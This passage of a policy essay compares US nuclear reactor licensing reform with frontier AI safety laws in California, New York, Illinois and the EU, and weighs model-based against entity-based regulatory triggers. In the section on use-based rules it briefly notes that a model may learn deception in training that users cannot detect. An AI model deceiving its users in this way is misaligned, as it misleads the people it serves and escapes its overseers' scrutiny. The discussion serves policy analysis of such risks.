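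Writing a rule for every kind of reactor proved difficult. The draft that NRC staff sent to the commissioners in 2023 contained two frameworks, and industry critics complained that it was longer and more burdensome than the rules it was supposed to improve on. In 2024 the commissioners told the staff to drop one framework.

The NRC published the final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. The rule gives designers more freedom to use risk analysis to show that a plant is safe. The NRC (2026) announced that applicants under the rule "will no longer need to seek exemptions" from requirements based on light-water reactors.

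Part 53 is optional. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, developers can now choose among Part 50, Part 53, and Part 52, a 1989 alternative that the NRC also developed with large light-water reactors in mind. This is what Mahoney and Thelen call layering, since Congress got a new rule without anyone abolishing the old ones. As of August 2026, the General Design Criteria still set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants.

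The old rules may soon change. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed to speed up the licensing of new reactors, and Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 both press the NRC to move faster. The NRC cited both when it made its mandatory hearings more flexible from 15 May 2026. The order goes further, requiring a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, and K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) points out that the NRC finished Part 53 during that revision. A president who wanted change could reopen rules that had stood for decades, though it is unclear whether the new rules will be as safe.

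### Two permits under the old rules

The two permits are the best direct evidence on whether the old rules shut out other designs, because the NRC granted both before Part 53 existed.

Kairos applied in September 2021 to build Hermes, a small test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hermes will use molten salt as its coolant and rely mainly on the coated particles of its TRISO fuel to contain radioactive material. The NRC accepted the application that November, finished its safety evaluation in June 2023 and issued the construction permit on 14 December 2023, according to the NRC's *Hermes* page. The reactor will produce 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity, so it is much easier to license than a commercial plant.

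TerraPower had a harder case when it applied in March 2024 to build a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The commissioners authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, and the NRC (2026) reported that its technical review had taken less than 18 months. Construction of the plant itself began in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). TerraPower expects to finish the plant in 2030 but still needs a separate licence to operate it.

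Official accounts differ on how rare the Natrium permit was. The NRC called it the first approval for a commercial non-light-water reactor in more than 40 years, while the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) called it the first such permit the NRC had ever issued. The NRC's predecessor, the AEC, had licensed several such reactors, including a gas-cooled plant in Colorado and a sodium-cooled one near Detroit. Other designs could be licensed in the 1950s and 1960s, and the 1971 criteria did not formally exclude them.

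Getting through licensing was expensive. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reported that TerraPower had spent more than a million staff hours on its application, according to its chief executive, Chris Levesque. That is about a year's work for 500 people. TerraPower also completed 15 technical reports for the NRC to review. The federal government shared the cost of design and licensing, and a company without such backing might never have started.

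Some of this work will be easier for the next applicant. Kairos soon applied to build a second plant, Hermes 2, and its safety review took roughly a year, compared with about 18 months for the first. Learning effects had long favoured light-water reactors, but they had started to help a competing design too.

The one clear refusal came in January 2022, when the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up with a very small sodium-based design, saying the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. Supporters of new reactors said the agency could think only in terms of light-water designs. The NRC's explanation is more convincing, because it approved two other unconventional reactors in the next few years.

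### Cost, fuel and customers

If licensing was not the main reason the alternatives remained so rare, a large part of the reason was their own record. Fort St. Vrain, the gas-cooled plant in Colorado, had repeated trouble with water getting into its helium coolant. Over its life it produced only about 15% of the electricity it could have made at full power, and its owner closed it in 1989. Fermi 1, the sodium-cooled plant near Detroit, suffered a partial fuel meltdown in 1966. In the early 1970s utilities ordered several larger gas-cooled plants, then cancelled all of them as demand for electricity slowed and costs rose.

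The Clinch River project in Tennessee allows a more direct test. It was a large, federally sponsored sodium-cooled reactor, and NRC staff completed their safety evaluation for its construction permit in March 1983. Its licensing was going reasonably well when Congress stopped funding the project later that year, mostly because of the cost.

Foreign experience supports the same conclusion. Britain had its own regulator and rules, and built gas-cooled reactors for decades. One of them, Dungeness B, took 18 years from order to first electricity. In 1987 the British government approved a light-water plant instead. France had already given up its gas-cooled design in 1969. American licensing rules cannot have caused either decision. Cowan could reply, plausibly, that American subsidies and experience had made light water more attractive abroad too, but that argument is about the technology rather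 than the licensing rules.

NuScale, an Oregon company, is a useful comparison because its small reactor uses light water. If the rules mainly hindered unfamiliar technology, its design should have been easy to certify. NuScale applied for certification at the end of 2016, and the NRC granted it in January 2023. The company said it had spent more than $500 million and two million working hours on the application. It also needed exemptions from several General Design Criteria, which are binding on light-water designs, because its reactor was too simple to need some of the equipment they require. Ten months after the certification, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled their first planned plant because its expected price had risen and too few customers had signed up.

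NuScale's two million hours and TerraPower's one million are not directly comparable, since a certification requires a more complete design than a construction permit does. Still, they suggest that much of the burden falls on any new design, including new kinds of light-water reactor. Conventional reactors struggled as well. Only two reactors have started operating under the 1989 process, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Both are large light-water units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and they opened seven years late at more than twice the original budget. For most of the past 40 years, American utilities have wanted almost no new reactors of any kind.

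TerraPower and Kairos both need uranium fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%, while existing light-water plants use uranium enriched to less than 5%. In December 2022 TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years because the only commercial supplier was Russian. There was no other supplier because nearly every customer owned a light-water reactor. Fuel supply, which is part of the rival explanation, is therefore also a case of lock-in, though of the kind Cowan describes.

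Under the three-part test in the previous section, licensing clearly meets only one condition. Some of the costs of switching came from the earlier choice, since applicants and the NRC had to rewrite criteria drafted for water-cooled plants. But it is doubtful that anyone had shown a better reactor, and where the reason for failure is known, money or engineering problems usually stopped the project before licensing could. The strongest reason to doubt this conclusion is that nobody can count the companies that looked at the rules and never applied. Part 53 may provide some evidence on this. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less and that it could halve the cost of an application. TerraPower's technical review was already that short under Part 50, so any surge of new applicants would have to come mainly from the lower cost.

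### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference between reactors and AI models is how long they last. American reactors start with a 40-year licence, and many owners have extended theirs to 60 or 80 years, so a plant supports fuel suppliers, operators and inspectors for decades. Developers replace their leading AI models within months, so today's models will not commit anyone to today's rules in the same way. If those rules last, it would have to be because of the people and routines around the models, such as compliance staff, auditors and standard tests.

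However, slow repairs to rules do more harm when products have short lives. The president signed the reactor law in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could just about write a coherent page. By the time Part 53 took effect, AI agents were doing whole days of skilled programming work. A seven-year delay is tolerable for a power plant that takes most of a decade to plan and build, but in AI it would span many generations of models.

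A second difference is that AI developers are less likely than reactor companies to push for repairs when a rule doesn't fit. TerraPower could not build until the NRC was satisfied, so an ill-fitting rule cost the company money and gave it and its supporters good reason to ask Congress for a better one. Current AI laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. If a new kind of system falls outside the categories in such a law, the developer has less to report and can carry on. Outdated AI rules are therefore more likely to miss new dangers than to hold back new designs, as outdated reactor rules do, and the company that knows most about the gap has little reason to complain about it.

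Both fields rely on tests made for the first design. A leak test on a containment building is no use for judging a reactor that keeps its radioactivity inside the fuel. Similarly, a developer could properly run every pre-release test designed for a single model and still learn little about a danger that arises elsewhere.

The NRC could get past this problem because it can judge any reactor, whatever its coolant, by how much radiation a person at the edge of the site would receive. That dose has a unit and a legal limit. AI regulators have no such measure. OpenAI's first framework did not specify how much "meaningfully improved assistance" was too much, even for the one kind of system it was written for. Until someone finds a better measure, a legislature that wants an AI rule to work for any design will have trouble deciding what the rule should measure.

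## Which laws adopted the framework design, and why do they look alike?

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois had no standard measure of AI risk comparable to radiation dose, so they let companies decide how to measure it. All three states require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer chooses its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. The European Union's law is broader, but companies that sign its official code of practice agree to write a similar document.

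### One veto and four laws

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have placed duties on developers, auditors, and operators of large computing clusters, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta judge in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the bill went much further than the EU's law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

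Legislators then drafted SB 53 to carry out the California report's recommendations. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the new bill as narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch". Like SB 1047, it covers only the largest models, so its lighter duties probably did more to win Newsom's signature than any change that addressed his stated objection to the earlier bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including their thresholds, their safeguards, their use of outside evaluators and the risks from using their own models internally. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of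 their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A company can break this law by ignoring its own framework, but the law sets no minimum for what the framework must achieve. In the statute's opening findings, legislators describe frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. They codified this practice, making it compulsory, because some developers were not reporting enough.

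New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to change it. She complained in a memorandum that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendment replaced much of the text with California's. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

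The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, still differs from SB 53 in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and add reporting requirements without a new statute.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The frameworks it requires must cover the same ten topics as California's. Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

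The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It gives few details, so these were left to a Code of Practice, which was finished in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter agree to write a framework before they put a model on the market, with risk tiers based on what the model can do. Signing is voluntary, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Under Article 55(2) of the Act, companies may use the code to show that they comply, and those that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

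| Law | Signed or adopted | Framework duties begin | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
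| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 (duties on models) | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, including its rules on reporting incidents, but companies have another year before they need a framework or an auditor. SB 53 sets no starting date for its main duties, so they follow California's default rule that most bills take effect on the first day of the next year, as GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains. CSIS gives SB 53's starting date as January 2027, which is when several state agencies have to produce their first reports under the law. CSIS also gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for most incident reports, but the enacted text sets 72 hours.

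Two other state bills had not passed when CSIS finished its research in June 2026. Massachusetts S. 2630 closely follows California's law. Michigan H.B. 4668 would require audits, as Illinois does, and would cover some models that cost far less to train.

### Agreement on how, but not on what

Caroli and Mehta compared nine documents: SB 1047, the three state laws, the Michigan and Massachusetts bills, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. For each, they recorded what developers have to do and which companies, models, and harms it covers.

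Caroli and Mehta found four measures in all nine documents: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses its models for dangerous capabilities and takes steps to reduce the risks. The documents differ mainly in scope. For example, some place duties only on developers, while others place them on auditors too. The EU's rules cover smaller models than the American laws do, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation.

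The statutes support this, but agreement among nine documents is weaker evidence than it seems. The four measures are nearly the same measure, because a safety framework is by definition a document about assessing and reducing risks. The documents also influenced one another. Anthropic wrote its proposal to shape the bills, and the state laws share whole passages. All three define a catastrophic risk, in nearly identical wording, as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An earlier Illinois bill that failed, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), copied California's plan for a public computing cluster and changed its name from CalCompute to ILCompute.

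Some similarity was also likely from the start, because Caroli and Mehta chose documents about managing severe risks from frontier models. They mention that Virginia and Connecticut have recently enacted a different design, which relies on independent verification organisations, but they left it out of the nine documents they compared. Their comparison shows that the framework design has spread widely, but not whether legislators weighed it against alternatives and preferred it.

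China's binding rules have a different design. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. The government, rather than the developer, decides whether a model passes. Much of the assessment is about content, including whether the model upholds "core socialist values". According to Zhang and colleagues, these rules mainly target content and security problems, not catastrophic risks.

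The framework idea has spread to China, but as a voluntary practice. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Zhang and colleagues see this as global convergence and recommend that Chinese regulators make frameworks mandatory. The recommendation shows that China had not done so. A large country can regulate AI models without the 2023–2024 design, though nobody has shown that China's approach would handle a catastrophic risk better.

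### Does the similarity make leaving harder?

Similar laws can still be easy to change. Lock-in depends on whether the causes of the similarity would also make it harder for a state to adopt a different design later.

The texts look alike partly because the same people worked on several of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was a prominent supporter of SB 1047 and then chaired the EU working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the EU group on transparency. The same advocacy groups and companies were also involved in several texts. The Secure AI Project was one of SB 53's three sponsors, according to a California Legislature analysis. In Illinois, legislators amended SB 315 to meet concerns from Anthropic and "Secure AI", presumably the Secure AI Project, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark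 AI accountability bill*.

This overlap explains why the laws started out alike, but it does little to make the design harder to abandon. If these people changed their minds, they could spread a new design just as quickly. The companies' political influence is more of an obstacle to change. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, and compulsory third-party evaluations were dropped from the drafts in both California and New York. But those defeats were political rather than a result of lock-in, since neither state yet had a framework law in operation.

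The laws also look alike because they borrow definitions. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number is now in three state laws. In Bell's terms, the threshold is not yet deeply embedded. Each state copied the definition into its own statute instead of referring to another state's, so for now California can easily change its threshold without affecting New York's. Changing it would become harder if Congress adopted a definition, because SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with a federal definition wherever that is consistent with the law's purposes.

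California, New York and Illinois each limit when a company can comply with state law by meeting a federal standard instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as accepting an equivalent federal standard, but California and New York accept one only for incident reporting. Illinois accepts one for the whole act, provided the federal rule is "substantially equivalent" in how it deals with catastrophic risk and requires audits at least as strict as the state's.

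Such a clause spares companies from doing the same work twice, but it also favors laws that resemble each other. Suppose Congress created an agency that tested models itself and told developers when they could release them. This might protect the public better, but it might not count as equivalent to an Illinois framework and audit. If it didn't, companies would have to comply with both systems until Illinois changed its law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February 2026, would have gone further and accepted a developer's agreement to follow the EU's safety requirements. SB 315 has no such provision, so the American and European systems are not legally tied together. They do overlap in practice. For example, OpenAI uses a single document for both California and the EU.

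Companies also prefer to write one set of documents, and of the four causes this comes closest to Arthur's increasing returns. If maintaining a framework costs a company 10 a year and filing it in each state costs 1, the company pays 14 when four states use the same design. If one state switches to a design that needs entirely different documents, the company pays 24. If all four switch together, it pays 14 again once the transition is over. A state that switches alone therefore adds 10 a year to the company's costs that a joint switch would not, which gives the company a reason to lobby against switching alone.

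However, the extra cost of 10 falls on companies with revenue of more than $500 million, not on the state. A second set of documents is a nuisance for firms of that size, but too minor to make them leave a market as large as New York. The example also suggests that companies will probably resist a new duty layered onto the existing framework less than they would resist a replacement. When a state adds a duty, as Illinois did with audits, companies pay only for that duty, whereas a replacement makes them pay for a whole new system.

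Caroli and Mehta suggest that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", since the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards it. New York's experience supports a weaker claim, that California's law clearly attracted imitators. New York had already enacted a different text and switched to California's within months, but the switch was easy because the original RAISE Act had never taken effect. No company had organised its work around it, and no official had started to enforce it. Abandoning the present design will probably be harder once companies and state offices have worked with it for several years. No state has tried to do so yet, so the evidence only covers how states adopted the design.

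### Similar laws as shared learning

A more favourable explanation for the resemblance is that legislators may have looked at what others had tried, kept the parts that seemed to work and corrected the rest. SB 315 fits this explanation well. Its framework duties come from California, while its 72-hour deadline and scale of penalties match New York's. Its audit requirement revives an idea that both states had dropped. New York abandoned a provision aimed at "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. Caroli and Mehta think legislators probably realised that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

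A common starting point is also less binding when the law sets few specific requirements. According to a later California Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. A developer could replace every test in its framework and still comply if it published the change and its reasons. In this respect the state laws are much looser than the General Design Criteria for reactors.

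The differences in scope also allow experiments. If the EU's broader coverage catches dangers that California's misses, other legislatures will be able to see it. A state could also learn from New York's rule-making office or the first Illinois audits.

These experiments vary the models, the risks and the reporting deadlines, but in nearly every case the developer still writes the framework and chooses the thresholds. The variation will probably reveal the problem if the basic procedure is sound and only its coverage is wrong. Comparing California with New York won't show whether developers are the wrong people to set the thresholds, because developers set them in both states. Testing that would require a jurisdiction where someone else sets the thresholds for catastrophic risks. No American state has tried this yet, though nothing in the other states' laws prevents it.

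### What a federal law could close off

Congress could bar states from choosing different rules by passing a law that preempts state law on the same subject. Preemption matters more than the other causes of similarity, which only make it harder for a state to choose differently. States have already preempted local rules in this way. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and Illinois reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state.

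The effect of a federal law would depend heavily on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules. A floor would require every developer to have a framework but let states demand more or test something different. If the law set a ceiling, Congress could copy the state design and forbid alternatives. Anyone who wanted a different design would then have to persuade Congress and the president instead of a single state legislature, and no state could try the alternative to show whether it worked.

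In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order instructing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order also created a litigation task force and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Zhang and colleagues point out that displacing the state laws would still generally take an act of Congress. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for such an act, which would place a light burden on developers and preempt existing and future state laws.

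The most developed proposal so far is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. According to CSIS, its rules for frontier models use the same core measures as the state laws. They also include verification organisations modelled on those of Virginia and Connecticut. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that leading developers would face audits twice a year. The draft drew opposition from House Democrats within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

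The three-year limit makes this much less dangerous than permanent preemption, since states could legislate again afterwards. But by then, companies and federal officials would be used to the national version, and Congress might find it easier to extend the suspension than to let it lapse.

Caroli and Mehta want Congress to build on the state laws, which they describe as test beds for policy. That is reasonable, because legislators would not have to invent a system and companies already know this one. But if the states are useful as test beds, a federal law that preempts them would lose part of that value by stopping them from testing anything else.

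Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would allow only narrow preemption, and only in exchange for a strong federal law. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball complain that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That criticism is fair for the three state laws but harder to sustain for the EU's, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe how they do so. Haykel and Kimball want government to set the standards and have a defined procedure for restricting a model's release.

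Federal officials have already intervened in releases without such a procedure. In June 2026 the government used an export control directive to bar people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. ARI adds that the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. So the framework laws have not stopped the federal government from trying a quite different approach when it was worried enough. But it acted case by case, and after a debate about reviewing models before release, an executive order made such reviews voluntary.

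In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. They take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that this makes a light-touch law the realistic compromise.

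If Londono is right, the state design is the obvious text to start from. It is already drafted, the largest companies can accept it, and its requirements are light enough that Trump might sign it. Republicans would probably want preemption in return. Deadlock would mean no federal safety law, but Michigan or any other state could still write a different kind of law.

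## Should the law cover the model or the company?

A state that wanted a different kind of law could start by changing what the law applies to. Model-based regulation covers a model based on its properties, such as its training compute. Use-based regulation covers particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, regardless of the model. Entity-based regulation covers a company based on its characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research, and can address the company's risky activities as a whole.

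The early safety frameworks were built around individual models, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois also start from the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House's science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argue that large developers would be a better target. They leave open how strict the rules should be. A law that covers companies could require only disclosure, or it could have regulators supervise them as closely as nuclear plants.

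### Why a model is a poor unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan use SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, as their example of a model-based law. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though no research had shown that models above that line were especially dangerous. Its supporters mostly saw the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this proxy works only while training compute is the main source of a model's abilities, which soon looked doubtful. They don't object to rough proxies in general, which are common in law.

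In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before answering. OpenAI taught it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also do better when they get more computing power for each question. A developer can therefore make such a model more capable without training it further, and so without bringing it any closer to a threshold for training compute.

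Training compute is also getting harder to count. States could reasonably disagree about whether a model's total should include the compute a larger model used to write practice problems for it, or the compute spent on a run that crashed and restarted or an experimental method that achieved nothing. A model above the threshold might also discover a better architecture that lets the developer train a powerful new model with little compute, and states could disagree about whether the first model's compute counts towards the second. The same model could then be covered by the law in one state but not in another.

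Legislators could instead cover models that have dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still dispute which abilities are dangerous, and that a model may acquire them partway through training, when testing is hardest. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would make them subject to the law.

Duties that apply at release depend on what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and connect them to other software. A law that required a full report for every adjustment would be unworkable, but a looser one could miss an important update. SB 53 leaves the question to large developers, who must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

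### Risks that belong to no single model

Some dangers would remain even if a legislature could define models perfectly. A developer might guard a secret algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur who disables its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch saboteurs. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules about how a company handles its models would not cover any of these failures.

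The danger a model poses can also depend on what it is combined with. If a developer has a highly capable autonomous model with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information, the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, although each falls below the threshold. If a company uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the company's staff, strategies and other models.

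California's law deals with some of this. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's framework must cover internal governance, internal use, and the protection of unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders. But the law doesn't mention protecting algorithms, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that arises from an incident involving a frontier model, so a swarm of small models would not qualify by itself.

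Use-based rules could cover the trading example, since they would apply to anyone who traded with AI. They are a poor fit for deception, because a model may learn it in training and users have little chance of detecting it. They can also apply very widely. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a small business might have had to write both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also say the bill exempted small businesses, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

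### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for an entity-based law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must involve advanced models, trained on large and varied data, that developers intend or can expect to match typical human reasoning across many kinds of tasks. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose to count only spending on computing.

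A company covered by the law might report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any big decision likely to make its systems much more capable or substantially increase the risk of severe harm. These duties would apply whether or not the company called the result a new model.

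American law already regulates some industries mainly by product and others mainly by company. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. The comparison is convincing for models that a developer runs on its own servers and keeps updating, but less so for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer loses control at release and the decision to release matters most.

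A company might try to escape the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in banking and labour law, and an attempt would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about a future in which cheap models can help make biological weapons. They think the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

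### How current laws mix the two

The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover a company based on the models it trains, then set the extent of its duties based on its revenue. Under California's SB 53, any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about it at release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework duties apply only if the company and its affiliates together also have more than $500 million in revenue.

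Revenue is an odd measure of a developer's importance. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above the threshold, it would have to report incidents in California but wouldn't need a safety framework. A spending test would cover it once it spent enough, even if it had no revenue.

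New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. Michigan's pending bill also has a spending criterion.

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but treats it only as a presumption. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the threshold as sufficient but not necessary. The European Commission can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission considers factors such as the model's benchmark results, training data and number of users.

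### One company, three models

Suppose a company earned $1 billion last year and spent $2 billion on AI research and development. Suppose also that computing costs $1 for every 10^18 operations. The company has three models:

- *Large* is a base model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of $300 million.
- *Small* is a distilled version of Large. Its training took 8 × 10^24 operations and cost $8 million.
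- *Reasoner* took 6 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25 and $90 million. The company also lets it use a hundred times the normal computing power on hard questions.

| Trigger | Large | Small | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: over 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's original text: over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
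| EU: presumption above 10^25 operations | Covered | Only if the Commission designates it | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: developer spends over $1 billion a year | Covered through the company | Covered through the company | Covered through the company |

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the total. If the company had used 5 × 10^25 operations for that stage instead of 3 × 10^25, Reasoner would have reached 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would have covered it. The extra computing power Reasoner uses on hard questions never counts, however much it improves the answers.

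Training Large makes the company a frontier developer under California law, and the company's revenue makes it a large frontier developer. But its framework has to cover only its frontier models, so the state doesn't require it to assess Small or Reasoner. If Reasoner were the most capable of the three, the company could obey the law without testing its best model. The company would probably test Reasoner anyway, as OpenAI tested o1-mini under its own framework in 2024, but it would be free to stop.

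So a law has to decide which companies it covers and, separately, what those companies must examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature could combine the two differently, for example by letting one model above 10^26 bring a company under the law and then regulating all of that company's risky activities. They call this a sensible intermediate step.

### If progress stops depending on bigger training runs

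*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why training thresholds were attractive. Pretraining is the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. For several years, more pretraining reliably produced better models, and it required scarce chips that only a few companies could afford. Regulators could track the chips, roughly predict what the next model would do, and leave everyone else alone.

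In early 2025, several leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs. Caputo argues that if pretraining had reached a limit, thresholds based on it would no longer track the sources of new abilities. The EU's power to designate models might not help much, because the Commission has limited staff and has to know which models to examine. Caputo suspects that regulators were implicitly relying on a short list of known companies. If so, the EU's model-based law already depends on watching companies.

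The same argument can count against a spending trigger. Caputo describes one future in which many companies reach the limit of pretraining and compete on ideas. A small firm might then build a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion. In another future, developers find new ways to turn computing power into progress, such as reinforcement learning or automated research, and the biggest spenders stay ahead. A spending trigger would work well in that case, while a training threshold could still miss important models.

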